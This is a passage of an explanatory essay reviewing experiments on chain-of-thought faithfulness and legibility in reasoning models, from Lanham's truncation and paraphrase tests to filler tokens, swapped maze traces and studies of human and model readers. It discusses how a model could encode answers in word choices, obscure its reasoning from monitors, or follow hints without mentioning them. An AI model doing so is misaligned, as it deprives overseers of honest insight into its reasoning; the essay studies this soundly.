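- Pasting in notes from a different multiplication keeps the style and length but loses the connection to the question.

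If a model fails after researchers delete a number from its reasoning, it may have needed the number itself or only the extra computation that another token provides. If it also fails when a dot replaces the number, it probably needed the number. Most of the experiments below compare a few changes of this kind.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried four such experiments in their 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant, before reasoning models existed. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

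In the first experiment, researchers cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer straight away. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's notes. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the notes, the model used the wrong figure, even though the question still gave the correct one. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

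A text can affect a model's answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting the reasoning short changed more answers on LogiQA than on any other set except AQuA. Counting changed answers is therefore useful, because accuracy alone would suggest that the model hardly used the text.

The paraphrase experiment is the most relevant to unreadable text because it tests whether the exact words matter. A model could in principle encode its answer in its choice of synonyms and recover it in later passes, while a person would see ordinary reasoning. An AQuA question has five options, so identifying one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Three choices between two synonyms, such as "so" and "thus", provide 3 bits, and even four sentences contain more choices than that.

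To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each chain, and the original model then continued from the reworded text. Rewording only complete chains would have proved little, because the last sentence usually states the answer. The paraphraser didn't see the question, so it was unlikely to add a solution of its own. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tasks. Rewording would have scrambled a code based on synonyms, so this is good evidence that the benefit of these chains came from their English meaning.

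This experiment would be harder to run on o3's reasoning, because a paraphraser has to understand what it is rewording. It might turn "They can inspect vantage of conversation" into "They can see the conversation". If o3 did equally well with the paraphrase, the paraphrase would contain whatever o3 needed. If o3 did worse, either the exact word mattered or the paraphraser had missed part of its meaning, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the score alone. The researcher should also test the original sentence with "vantage" deleted. If o3 did just as well without the word, its success with the paraphrase wouldn't be evidence that the paraphrase is accurate.

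### How a row of dots can compute

In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, using up to as many tokens as the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some. Extra computation alone therefore didn't explain why reasoning helped this model, though the model had presumably never learned to use a long row of dots.

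Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a model could learn. They used a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring tens. For example, the list might be

A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both the first column (7 + 2 + 1) and the second (5 + 2 + 3).

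Comparing pairs suits a transformer, the type of network behind these models, because each layer lets every position use information from all the earlier ones. Triples are harder because there are many more of them: a list of 12 strings has 66 pairs but 220 triples. In a written chain of thought, the model can reduce the problem to pairs by listing the sum of each pair and checking whether a third string completes it. C and D add up to 35, and B completes that sum, so the chain contains "CD B".

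Dots can do the same work without any of it appearing in the text:

1. In one layer, each dot takes in a different pair of strings, and its activations represent their sum.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks through the list for a third string that would bring its sum to zero.
3. The position that gives the answer looks across all the dots to see whether any of them has found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained small models with four layers and 34 million parameters. With six strings, the models could solve the puzzle with or without dots. With 12, the models with dots were right 100% of the time, while those without dots were right only 66% of the time, close to chance, even after five times as much training. To check that the dots were responsible, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots,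 reaching 98% with about 60% of them.

But the models learned this only with special training, in which half of the examples contained the written sums of pairs and the other half had dots in the same places. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on a slightly longer puzzle, no better than without dots. Training on written examples in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones didn't help either, although people's written reasoning usually looks more like that.

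Every dot is the same, so writing one can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom the way writing 391 can. Dots therefore let a model do more things at once but not more things in sequence, and no training can change this. In complexity theory, a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve. A transformer that writes a long enough chain of thought can go beyond that class.

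o3's loops repeat the same few words, which makes them almost as predictable as a row of dots, so each new word carries very little information. If the loops help o3 at all by providing room for computation, they should help with work that can be done in parallel. o3 would still have to write out a long series of dependent steps elsewhere in the text.

### Newer models and filler

Newer models sometimes benefit from filler, although Pfau's team thought that those of early 2024 were unlikely to. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems without reasoning first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems right. Its score rose to 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, to 50% with a row of dots, and to 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", the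 scrambled Latin that designers use as dummy text. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well.

The prompt told the model that the numbers were there to give it more space. Leaving out that explanation, or calling the numbers distractors, made almost no difference, which suggests that the model's improvement didn't depend on the explanation.

Filler doesn't help every model. On generated arithmetic problems, adding 100 filler numbers raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59% but lowered that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%. Gemini 3 Pro improved to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also improved with repetition but gained almost nothing from filler.

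These results show that strange reasoning text could plausibly help a model without meaning anything, since lorem ipsum has no message for Opus 4.5 to find. But filler helped much less than ordinary reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems, about 45 percentage points more than with neither reasoning nor filler. Filler added about 6 points, roughly an eighth as much. The filler was also in the prompt, and Greenblatt didn't test whether models write filler in their own reasoning to get extra computation.

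### Search notes from the wrong maze

Meaningless text helped much more in an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. They chose mazes because a computer can check every line of the reasoning, which is practically impossible with pages of natural language.

Their models learned to write out a search by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A\* keeps an open list of cells it might explore next, and gives each cell *n* a score:

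*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start, and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, closes it and adds its neighbours to the open list. A line such as "create 3 4 c5 c7" records that the algorithm added the cell at column 3, row 4, which is 5 moves from the start and at least 7 from the goal. The researchers' checker follows these lines and marks the whole trace as invalid if any line is illegal, such as one that explores a wall.

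They trained some models on 500,000 mazes with the correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its correct final path but came with the record of a search through a different maze. They then trained both kinds of model further with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model found a legal path on new mazes of the type it was trained on. The figures in brackets show the share of those successes in which the entire trace was valid.

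| Training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only, no traces | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% (97.7%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Correct traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% (98.2%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Swapped traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

The models with swapped traces did at least as well as the others, and far better on the mazes with random walls, even though their traces were always invalid. A trace can therefore help a lot without describing a search of the maze being solved.

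After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces kept writing valid ones in the mazes without loops. In the mazes with random walls, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, but its traces got worse. The share of these mazes in which it found a path and wrote a valid trace fell from about 46% (0.562 × 0.811) to about 39%. The share in which it found a path after an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%, which accounts for the entire improvement. This is a clear example of outcome-based training improving the answers while letting the reasoning text lose its original meaning.

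An invalid trace could still be useful, though. Each operation takes about five tokens, so a trace of 2,500 tokens contains around 500 operations. A model that got each operation right 99.9% of the time, independently, would write a valid trace of that length only 61% of the time, and most of its invalid traces would contain a single error. Valmeekam and colleagues chose the strict standard to check the trace as a whole, but it can't distinguish an otherwise good trace with one error from nonsense.

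The swapped traces also show only that a model can learn to do without the content, not that a model trained on correct traces ignores it. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell as the proportion of swapped traces rose, then recovered as the proportion approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if models never used the content of correct traces, it is hard to see why a few wrong ones would do harm. A model may rely on the traces when they are usually right, and stop when they are always irrelevant.

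Swapped traces may also do unusually little harm on mazes. The arithmetic models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* did much worse with swapped traces as problems required more operations. One difference is that the answer to a maze is itself a long list of moves. Each move goes back into the model's input, so the model can work through the route while writing its answer. It can't do this with a school arithmetic problem, because the answer is a single number.

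### The case against calling it thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the maze experiment, draw on it and similar work in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that researchers should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. They accept that the text improves answers, but they think the belief that it shows users how the model reached its answer has little support and gives people false confidence.

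The claim is narrower than the title suggests. It doesn't cover the summaries that companies show to users, or the commands a model sends to other software, which have to mean something outside the model. It also leaves room to study how the tokens help the model. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens provide a scaffold for fitting the model to the solutions. The position therefore allows an odd word to have a regular use within the model, as long as nobody assumes that this use matches the word's English meaning.

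One of their arguments concerns the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's training. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such inner state, and that its next forward pass differs from the last only because the input has one more token. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the pass that produced "aha" may have detected an error in an earlier line, and later passes can use the activations it computed. "Aha" could then be a sign of that detection. Researchers would have to test whether it is in any given case, and Kambhampati and colleagues are right that people usually just assume it.

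In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful, though related words may help. o3's marinades would then differ from its clear English sentences only in how they look to us. This is an extreme version of function without meaning. The television example counts against it as a general account, because a changed percentage led the 2023 model to the wrong number that followed from the change by arithmetic, which we wouldn't expect if the text worked like mumbling.

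Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons like a person. As evidence, Bubeck pointed to the chain of thought behind a mathematical proof that OpenAI had released. But the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, so readers can't tell from it what the raw reasoning looked like.

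The maze models are also very different from o3. They have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were not trained on human language. A large model already uses thousands of words in regular ways before its reasoning training starts, so its later passes are more likely to use what earlier ones wrote. Valmeekam and colleagues partly addressed this difference by training an existing language model with 8 billion parameters on their mazes, and the results were largely similar. But the traces were still artificial, and all the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that such findings might not apply to the newest models.

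### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about large models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, which tested eleven open models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on their own reasoning about ordinary mathematics problems. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of the reasoning, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They ran this test once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, because a step might matter only when the earlier ones are unreliable. A step's score is the average size of the two changes.

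Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are corrupted. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.10, which is 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, both larger models. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

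A step can score low even if the model needs it, because the test measures the step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. Early in a long problem, the model may get the answer wrong whether or not the step is correct, so the score will be close to zero even if everything later depends on that step. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

The pruning experiment has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's finished reasoning, and the model's accuracy barely fell. It fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. But the later steps in a finished chain already contain the results of the earlier ones, so the model may have needed the deleted steps to produce those that remained.

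Retraining provides better evidence, because the model then has to find the answer with shorter reasoning. The researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 pruned chains. Its average reasoning on the mathematics problems shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732.) Its accuracy stayed at 88%, so at least some of what it used to write was unnecessary.

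Text can have meaning even when the model doesn't need it to reach its answer. If a calculation is right 95% of the time, even a perfect check will leave the answer unchanged in 95 cases out of 100, and "this is correct" will be true in all of them. The model can also often do without abandoned approaches once it has found a better one. These steps were in readable English and had meaning even though they were unnecessary, so "overshadow" shouldn't be judged meaningless just because the model can do without it. If deleting the word has no effect, it probably has no function there, but it could still report something, like the phrase "parted ledger C" in the chemistry quiz.

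### What models can do without writing anything

Whether a model needs its reasoning depends heavily on how hard the task is for that model. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets of questions. Larger models could more often answer correctly without reasoning. Reasoning also changed fewer answers on addition problems when the sums were easier.

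Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with a 50% success rate and no chain of thought. Across 43 benchmarks, this length was about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, and it has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood Research suggests that companies track it as a lower bound on how much hidden reasoning a model could do.

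OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what drives the ability to reason without a chain of thought. One factor is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reasoning training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, and so did models with certain changes to their architecture. In a post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and urges other companies to publish their figures. Developers lower perplexity whenever they improve a model's basic training, so the amount of reasoning that models can do without a chain of thought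 will probably keep growing.

The same study measures controllability, which is roughly how well a model can change the way it writes its reasoning when it has a reason to. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. A model would need this control to obscure its reasoning deliberately, but having it is not evidence that o3 or any other model has done so. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

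Deletion tests become harder to interpret as models get better at answering without written reasoning. If a model can answer a question without writing out any reasoning, it can also answer it without the unintelligible words, whatever they mean. The result will look like evidence that the words are meaningless, even if they would have been essential on a harder problem.

When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write down something it can use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they reason for longer. This fits the 2023 experiments, where the model depended most on its written reasoning for algebra, the subject in which it did worst without it. It also fits the theory about dots, since a long enough series of dependent steps requires the model to write words that differ from one another.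 But a word can carry a result to a later pass even if people can't understand it. A harder task makes the text more likely to have content, but training has to make that content readable to people.

### Applying the tests to words people cannot read

These experiments altered ordinary English, artificial search records, or deliberately added filler. None used text like o3's, but they show how to test odd words fairly.

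The problems should be hard enough that the model fails without any reasoning. Loops and isolated words need separate tests. Swapping odd words is safer than deleting them, because a gap may confuse the model, as the missing reasoning may have confused the loan model. A researcher who deletes words could first train the model a little on the altered text, though with enough training it might learn a new way to solve the problem, as the maze models did.

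Each result would then fit some of the three readings better than others:

| Result | The words have a meaning people have not learned | The words help but mean nothing | The words neither help nor mean anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the odd words does no harm, even on hard problems | Possible if they report something the model does not need to read back | Counts against it | Expected |
| Deleting them does harm, even after practice without them | Expected if later steps use them | Expected | Counts against it |
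| The same number of dots works as well as the odd words, but deleting them does harm | Counts against their meaning having any use | Expected | Counts against it |
| Exchanging one odd word for another changes the next step in a regular way | Expected if the next step uses the word | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Odd passages from other problems work as well as the model's own | Counts against any use for what they say about this problem | Expected | Expected |
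| A plain English translation works as well as the original, while a deletion or a deliberately wrong translation does harm | Strong support, and evidence that the translation is good | Very hard to explain | Very hard to explain |
| A plain English translation works worse than the original | Possible if the translator missed something or the exact wording matters | Possible if the original words trigger useful computation | Possible only if the translation itself distracts the model |

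## What readers can recover from the text

Researchers have measured how well people and models understand other models' reasoning. They mostly used text far clearer than o3's, but the results are still relevant because readers often made mistakes even when they knew every word.

### Grades for legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model judge grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility depends on whether the person who asked the question could follow the text without help. Coverage depends on whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

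The judge's instructions include worked examples. In one set, the question is how long the hypotenuse of a right triangle is if the other sides are 3 and 4:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete derivation from Pythagoras' theorem, in English | 4 | 4 |
| A complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the statement that the model must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A swimmer sees clouds shaped like 3² + 4² and 9 + 16, and a bird sings about the number 5 | 2 | 2 |
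| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

The German derivation gets no marks for legibility because the question was in English. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose this rule so that an unexpected change of language would be flagged, even if many people could read the result.

In one study, researchers graded only reasoning chains that led to a correct answer on a difficult problem. A confused model may write confused text, and they wanted to measure how clearly models reason when the reasoning works. To check the judge, they damaged good chains by encoding them, rewriting them in an invented language, or having a model imitate the odd style that Schoen's team had reported. Legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed steps instead, coverage fell, but legibility often stayed high.

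All five models tested did very well on undamaged text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% and 98.1%, and the lowest scorer, Qwen3 235B, got 97.3% and 95.3%. No chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The tests required access to a model's raw reasoning, so they did not include o3.

The two grades are useful because they separate text that is hard to read from text that leaves things out. But the judge can give the German derivation full coverage only because it reads German. If the random letters were a cipher the judge didn't know, their coverage grade would still be 0. A low coverage grade for "vantage illusions parted" could therefore mean that the reasoning is missing or that the judge can't read it. Emmons and colleagues define coverage by what an expert would find after decoding the text, which doesn't help if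 no expert can decode it.

### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

A judge gives an opinion about a text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test whether a reader can do anything with it. Their readers are small language models, and the procedure is simple:

1. A strong model solves a problem, and the researchers split its chain of thought into sentences.
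2. They give a weak model the problem and the first few sentences.
3. The weak model continues from there, for up to 1,024 tokens, and answers.
4. The researchers repeat this with longer and longer beginnings, until the weak model sees the whole chain.

The main score, which the researchers call transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy across all these lengths. If the model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the chain, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is (20 + 40 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 52.5%. The researchers used much finer steps of 2%.

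The 84,396 reasoning chains came from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law school admission tests. The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The most accurate strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems, but its chains were among the least useful to the weak readers.

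Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models write the least useful reasoning, which seems too strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and their chains ranked first and third for transfer. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer had a weak negative correlation of −0.35. Length predicted transfer better, with a correlation of 0.68, so spelling things out helps a weak reader. Length doesn't fully explain transfer, though, because the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it.

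A weak model could also do well by copying the answer once the chain has stated it. The researchers checked for this by finding where the correct answer first appeared in each chain. Chains in which it appeared later transferred less well, but the correlations were small, between −0.12 and −0.27.

In a further experiment, weak models judged whether a chain had reached the right answer. On mathematics, they raised fewer false alarms about chains from models with high transfer scores. On graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared after adjustment for length, and Roytburg and colleagues suspect that the small models didn't know enough science. A reader who understands a chain's language may still lack the knowledge to check it.

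This method would suit o3's odd words, because it doesn't require anyone to know what they mean. A researcher could give a weak model some of o3's reasoning with and without the odd words and compare the results. If the words helped a model from another company, they would probably carry information it could read. If they didn't help, that would show little, because the weak model never went through the training in which o3 learned to use them. The results might also differ for human readers, whom Roytburg and colleagues didn't test.

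### Readable text that judges mark down

Model judges can also make the simpler mistake of giving low legibility scores to text that makes sense. Bernick's April 2026 post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* examines the scores that GPT-4o gave in Jozdien's study of illegible reasoning. When Bernick had GPT-4o grade the same R1 chains again, the new scores largely matched the old ones, but this consistency doesn't rule out a systematic bias. When other models graded another set of chains with the same instructions, they disagreed considerably.

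Bernick also generated new R1 chains and, like nostalgebraist in the R1 re-run, found no gibberish. The worst of these chains, which GPT-4o scored a 5, concerns a chemistry question about what a ring-shaped molecule turns into after four reactions. R1 works through the reactions in ordinary English and settles on a structure. It then works at length on how the attached groups are arranged in space. It changes its answer, tries several times to write the molecule in a notation called SMILES, fails, and concludes that the question probably doesn't require the arrangement. A chemist could follow this text. However, this is only one example, and Bernick didn't test whether technical difficulty by itself produces worse scores.

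The evidence is more systematic for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model whose text did score badly again when Bernick re-ran it. QwQ often switches to Chinese. Bernick had a model translate a random sample of the foreign-language snippets, and nearly all made sense in context. Yet reasoning chains with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to score badly. So were chains full of expressions such as "wait" and "hmm", which QwQ writes when it backtracks. Repetition was not linked to bad scores.

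Longer chains probably contain more Chinese, more hesitation and more real nonsense, so these counts can't show what affected the judge's scores. GPT-4o's written explanations are better evidence, because they mentioned language switching and confusion more often when the score was bad.

In Jozdien's paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. According to Bernick, the model in this experiment was QwQ. If the judge counted coherent Chinese and genuine second thoughts as illegible, the cut also removed a lot of working that a bilingual reader could follow. We would expect that loss to reduce accuracy whether or not the gibberish helped, so the drop would not show that it did.

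The judges are partly right about backtracking, though. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that long chains of thought overloaded people who were looking for errors, and that they struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. Some checked the initial plan, while others went straight to the key assumptions. A bad score for backtracking is therefore reasonable if it measures how much effort a reader needs, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of how much of the text is meaningless.

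### Two similar steps and one correct answer

A reader who understands every sentence of a model's reasoning may still not know which ones affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps from a model's long solution to a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made "an error in the problem setup" and decides to check again, which made no difference to its chance of reaching its correct final answer. Later it writes that "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This step exposed a sign error in the position of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

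To measure this, Du and colleagues use a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage. In DeepSeek's training, the advantage compared a whole attempt with other attempts at the same question. Here it applies to one step:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

In this formula, *s* is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches a particular answer if it continues freely from *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same chance if it continues after step *a*. A positive advantage means the step made that answer more likely. The researchers mostly calculated this for the model's original answer, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what had led the model to it.

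Nobody can read these chances off the model directly, so the researchers had it continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the answer. In the geometry problem, the figures correspond to about 26 of the 50 continuations before the second step and 47 after it:

47/50 − 26/50 = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

Fifty continuations are enough to detect a jump that large, but not a small one. For a chance near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, so an apparent change of 0.1 after a single step could easily be luck. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts over the whole series. They called a step consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the chance by more than 0.1.

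Few steps passed this test. The researchers mainly used small Qwen3 models, with ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems. Under 2% of the steps were consequential in the smallest model's responses when its long "thinking" mode was off.

The researchers then tested whether a reader could find the consequential steps from the text alone. Four language models served as judges and rated each step. The researchers also trained versions of the same models as critics, using many chains for which they had already measured the advantages. They scored each reader by how well its ranking put the consequential steps at the top. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect reader couldn't score 1, because the measured advantages contain noise, so the researchers estimated the highest score the noise allowed.

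The untrained judges did badly. Larger ones were better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of what the noise allowed on problems like those used to train the critics. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Critics' results on new problems of the same kind | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
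| Highest ranking score the noise allowed | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of their top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Readers found the consequential step more often in wrong responses than in correct ones, perhaps partly because in wrong responses it is often the step that gives the final answer, which any reader can spot. Mistakes may also be easier to recognise than good ideas. Even trained readers mostly missed the important steps in correct responses, which are the real "aha moments".

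Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little usable information about which steps matter. That seems plausible, but readers may still have understood the text. The advantage of a step depends on what the model would have done without it. If the model was about to find the sign error anyway, the suspicion about point A would have had almost no advantage. The sentence would have been the same either way, so a reader could understand it fully and still not know the step's advantage.

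For the same reason, a step can be necessary and have no advantage. If the model that works out 17 × 23 × 31 by writing 391 first almost always gets the answer right, its chance of success is already close to 100% before it writes 391, so writing it adds nothing. But the model might fail if someone deleted the 391 and stopped it from writing the number again. Du and colleagues make this point with a logic problem. They consider it a strength of their measure because the measure identifies the steps that changed the model's chance of success, but it would be a poor measure of which words have meaning.

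With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model performed better because it had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 continuations includes the reasoning still to come, so a high chance of success at the start could equally mean that the model reliably works out the answer as it writes.

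### People as readers

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could identify which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. Each person answered 50 four-option questions, and they averaged 29%, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%, and neither experience with AI nor a scientific background made a significant difference. People may still do better than model judges, since models learned their language from people.

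The researchers established the correct answers by experiment. They deleted one sentence from a chain and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving school arithmetic problems that both models always got right.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the reader has to pick the sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option repeats the problem's facts, including the 60 metres. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that remark was deleted, the model instead began, "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the sentence with the facts made no such difference, presumably because they were still in the question.

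This example shows a gap between how people read the text and how the model uses it, but the test is narrow. The remark affected which sentence came next, but the model could have reached 540 metres either way. Someone who chose the sentence with the facts would have been wrong about the next sentence but right about the arithmetic. Because the model always chose the most probable token, a tiny change in the probabilities could also switch it to a different sentence.

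People scored 37.8% on R1's text but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. They can't have been choosing at random, because on half of all the questions at least 50% of them picked the same option. That option was right only 40% of the time, so people seem to have shared a reading of the text that often didn't match the model's.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use our language under very different rules. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they didn't compare the models' text with people's own notes. It isn't obvious that readers could predict what a student would write next if someone deleted "hmm, let me see" from the student's working. The problems were also so easy that the models may hardly have needed the text to solve them. Readers might predict better on hard problems, where later steps depend on earlier results.

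Another study asked people for ratings, which have no chance level for comparison. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied whether the reasoning that is best for training a model is also the easiest for people to understand. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in someone's life overlapped. Each model learned from four kinds of text in turn: R1's raw reasoning, short summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

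R1's raw reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, while the correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. But people found R1's text the hardest to understand. The researchers recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, and each person rated five examples from 1 to 5. For the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", R1's text scored 3.46, compared with 4.27 for the explanations, 4.55 for the summaries and 4.56 for the correct traces. People also found R1's text far more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the correct traces.

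So the text that worked best for training was not the best for people. A rating of 3.46 is still above the middle of the scale, and most of these readers probably felt they had more or less followed R1. The study didn't test whether they had understood it. It measured faithfulness by asking whether the reasoning was free of gaps and agreed with the given facts. An explanation could meet both conditions and have nothing to do with how the model found its answer.

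A near-perfect legibility grade doesn't mean that people will find a text easy to follow. Bhambri and colleagues found that people had to work hard to follow R1's reasoning on easy problems, though Google DeepMind's judge gave it 99.2% for legibility on much harder ones. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Causes that fluent text leaves out

Even a reader who understands all of the text can learn only what it contains. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that models leave out things that affected their answers. As Du and colleagues describe these tests, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The models often follow the hint but don't mention it in their reasoning, so nothing there would alert a reader to its influence.

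Du's team repeated the test with its own measure. A small Qwen3 model judged 100 accounts of personal conflicts. For each account, the community that had discussed it largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The model said the writer was not in the wrong in 37% of cases without a hint, and in 95% with a hint in that direction. The hint also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the hint, the model usually wrote a case for one side, but its answer hardly depended on what it wrote.

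The text can also mislead a reader about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, across nine open models, the text often continued after the model had settled on an answer.

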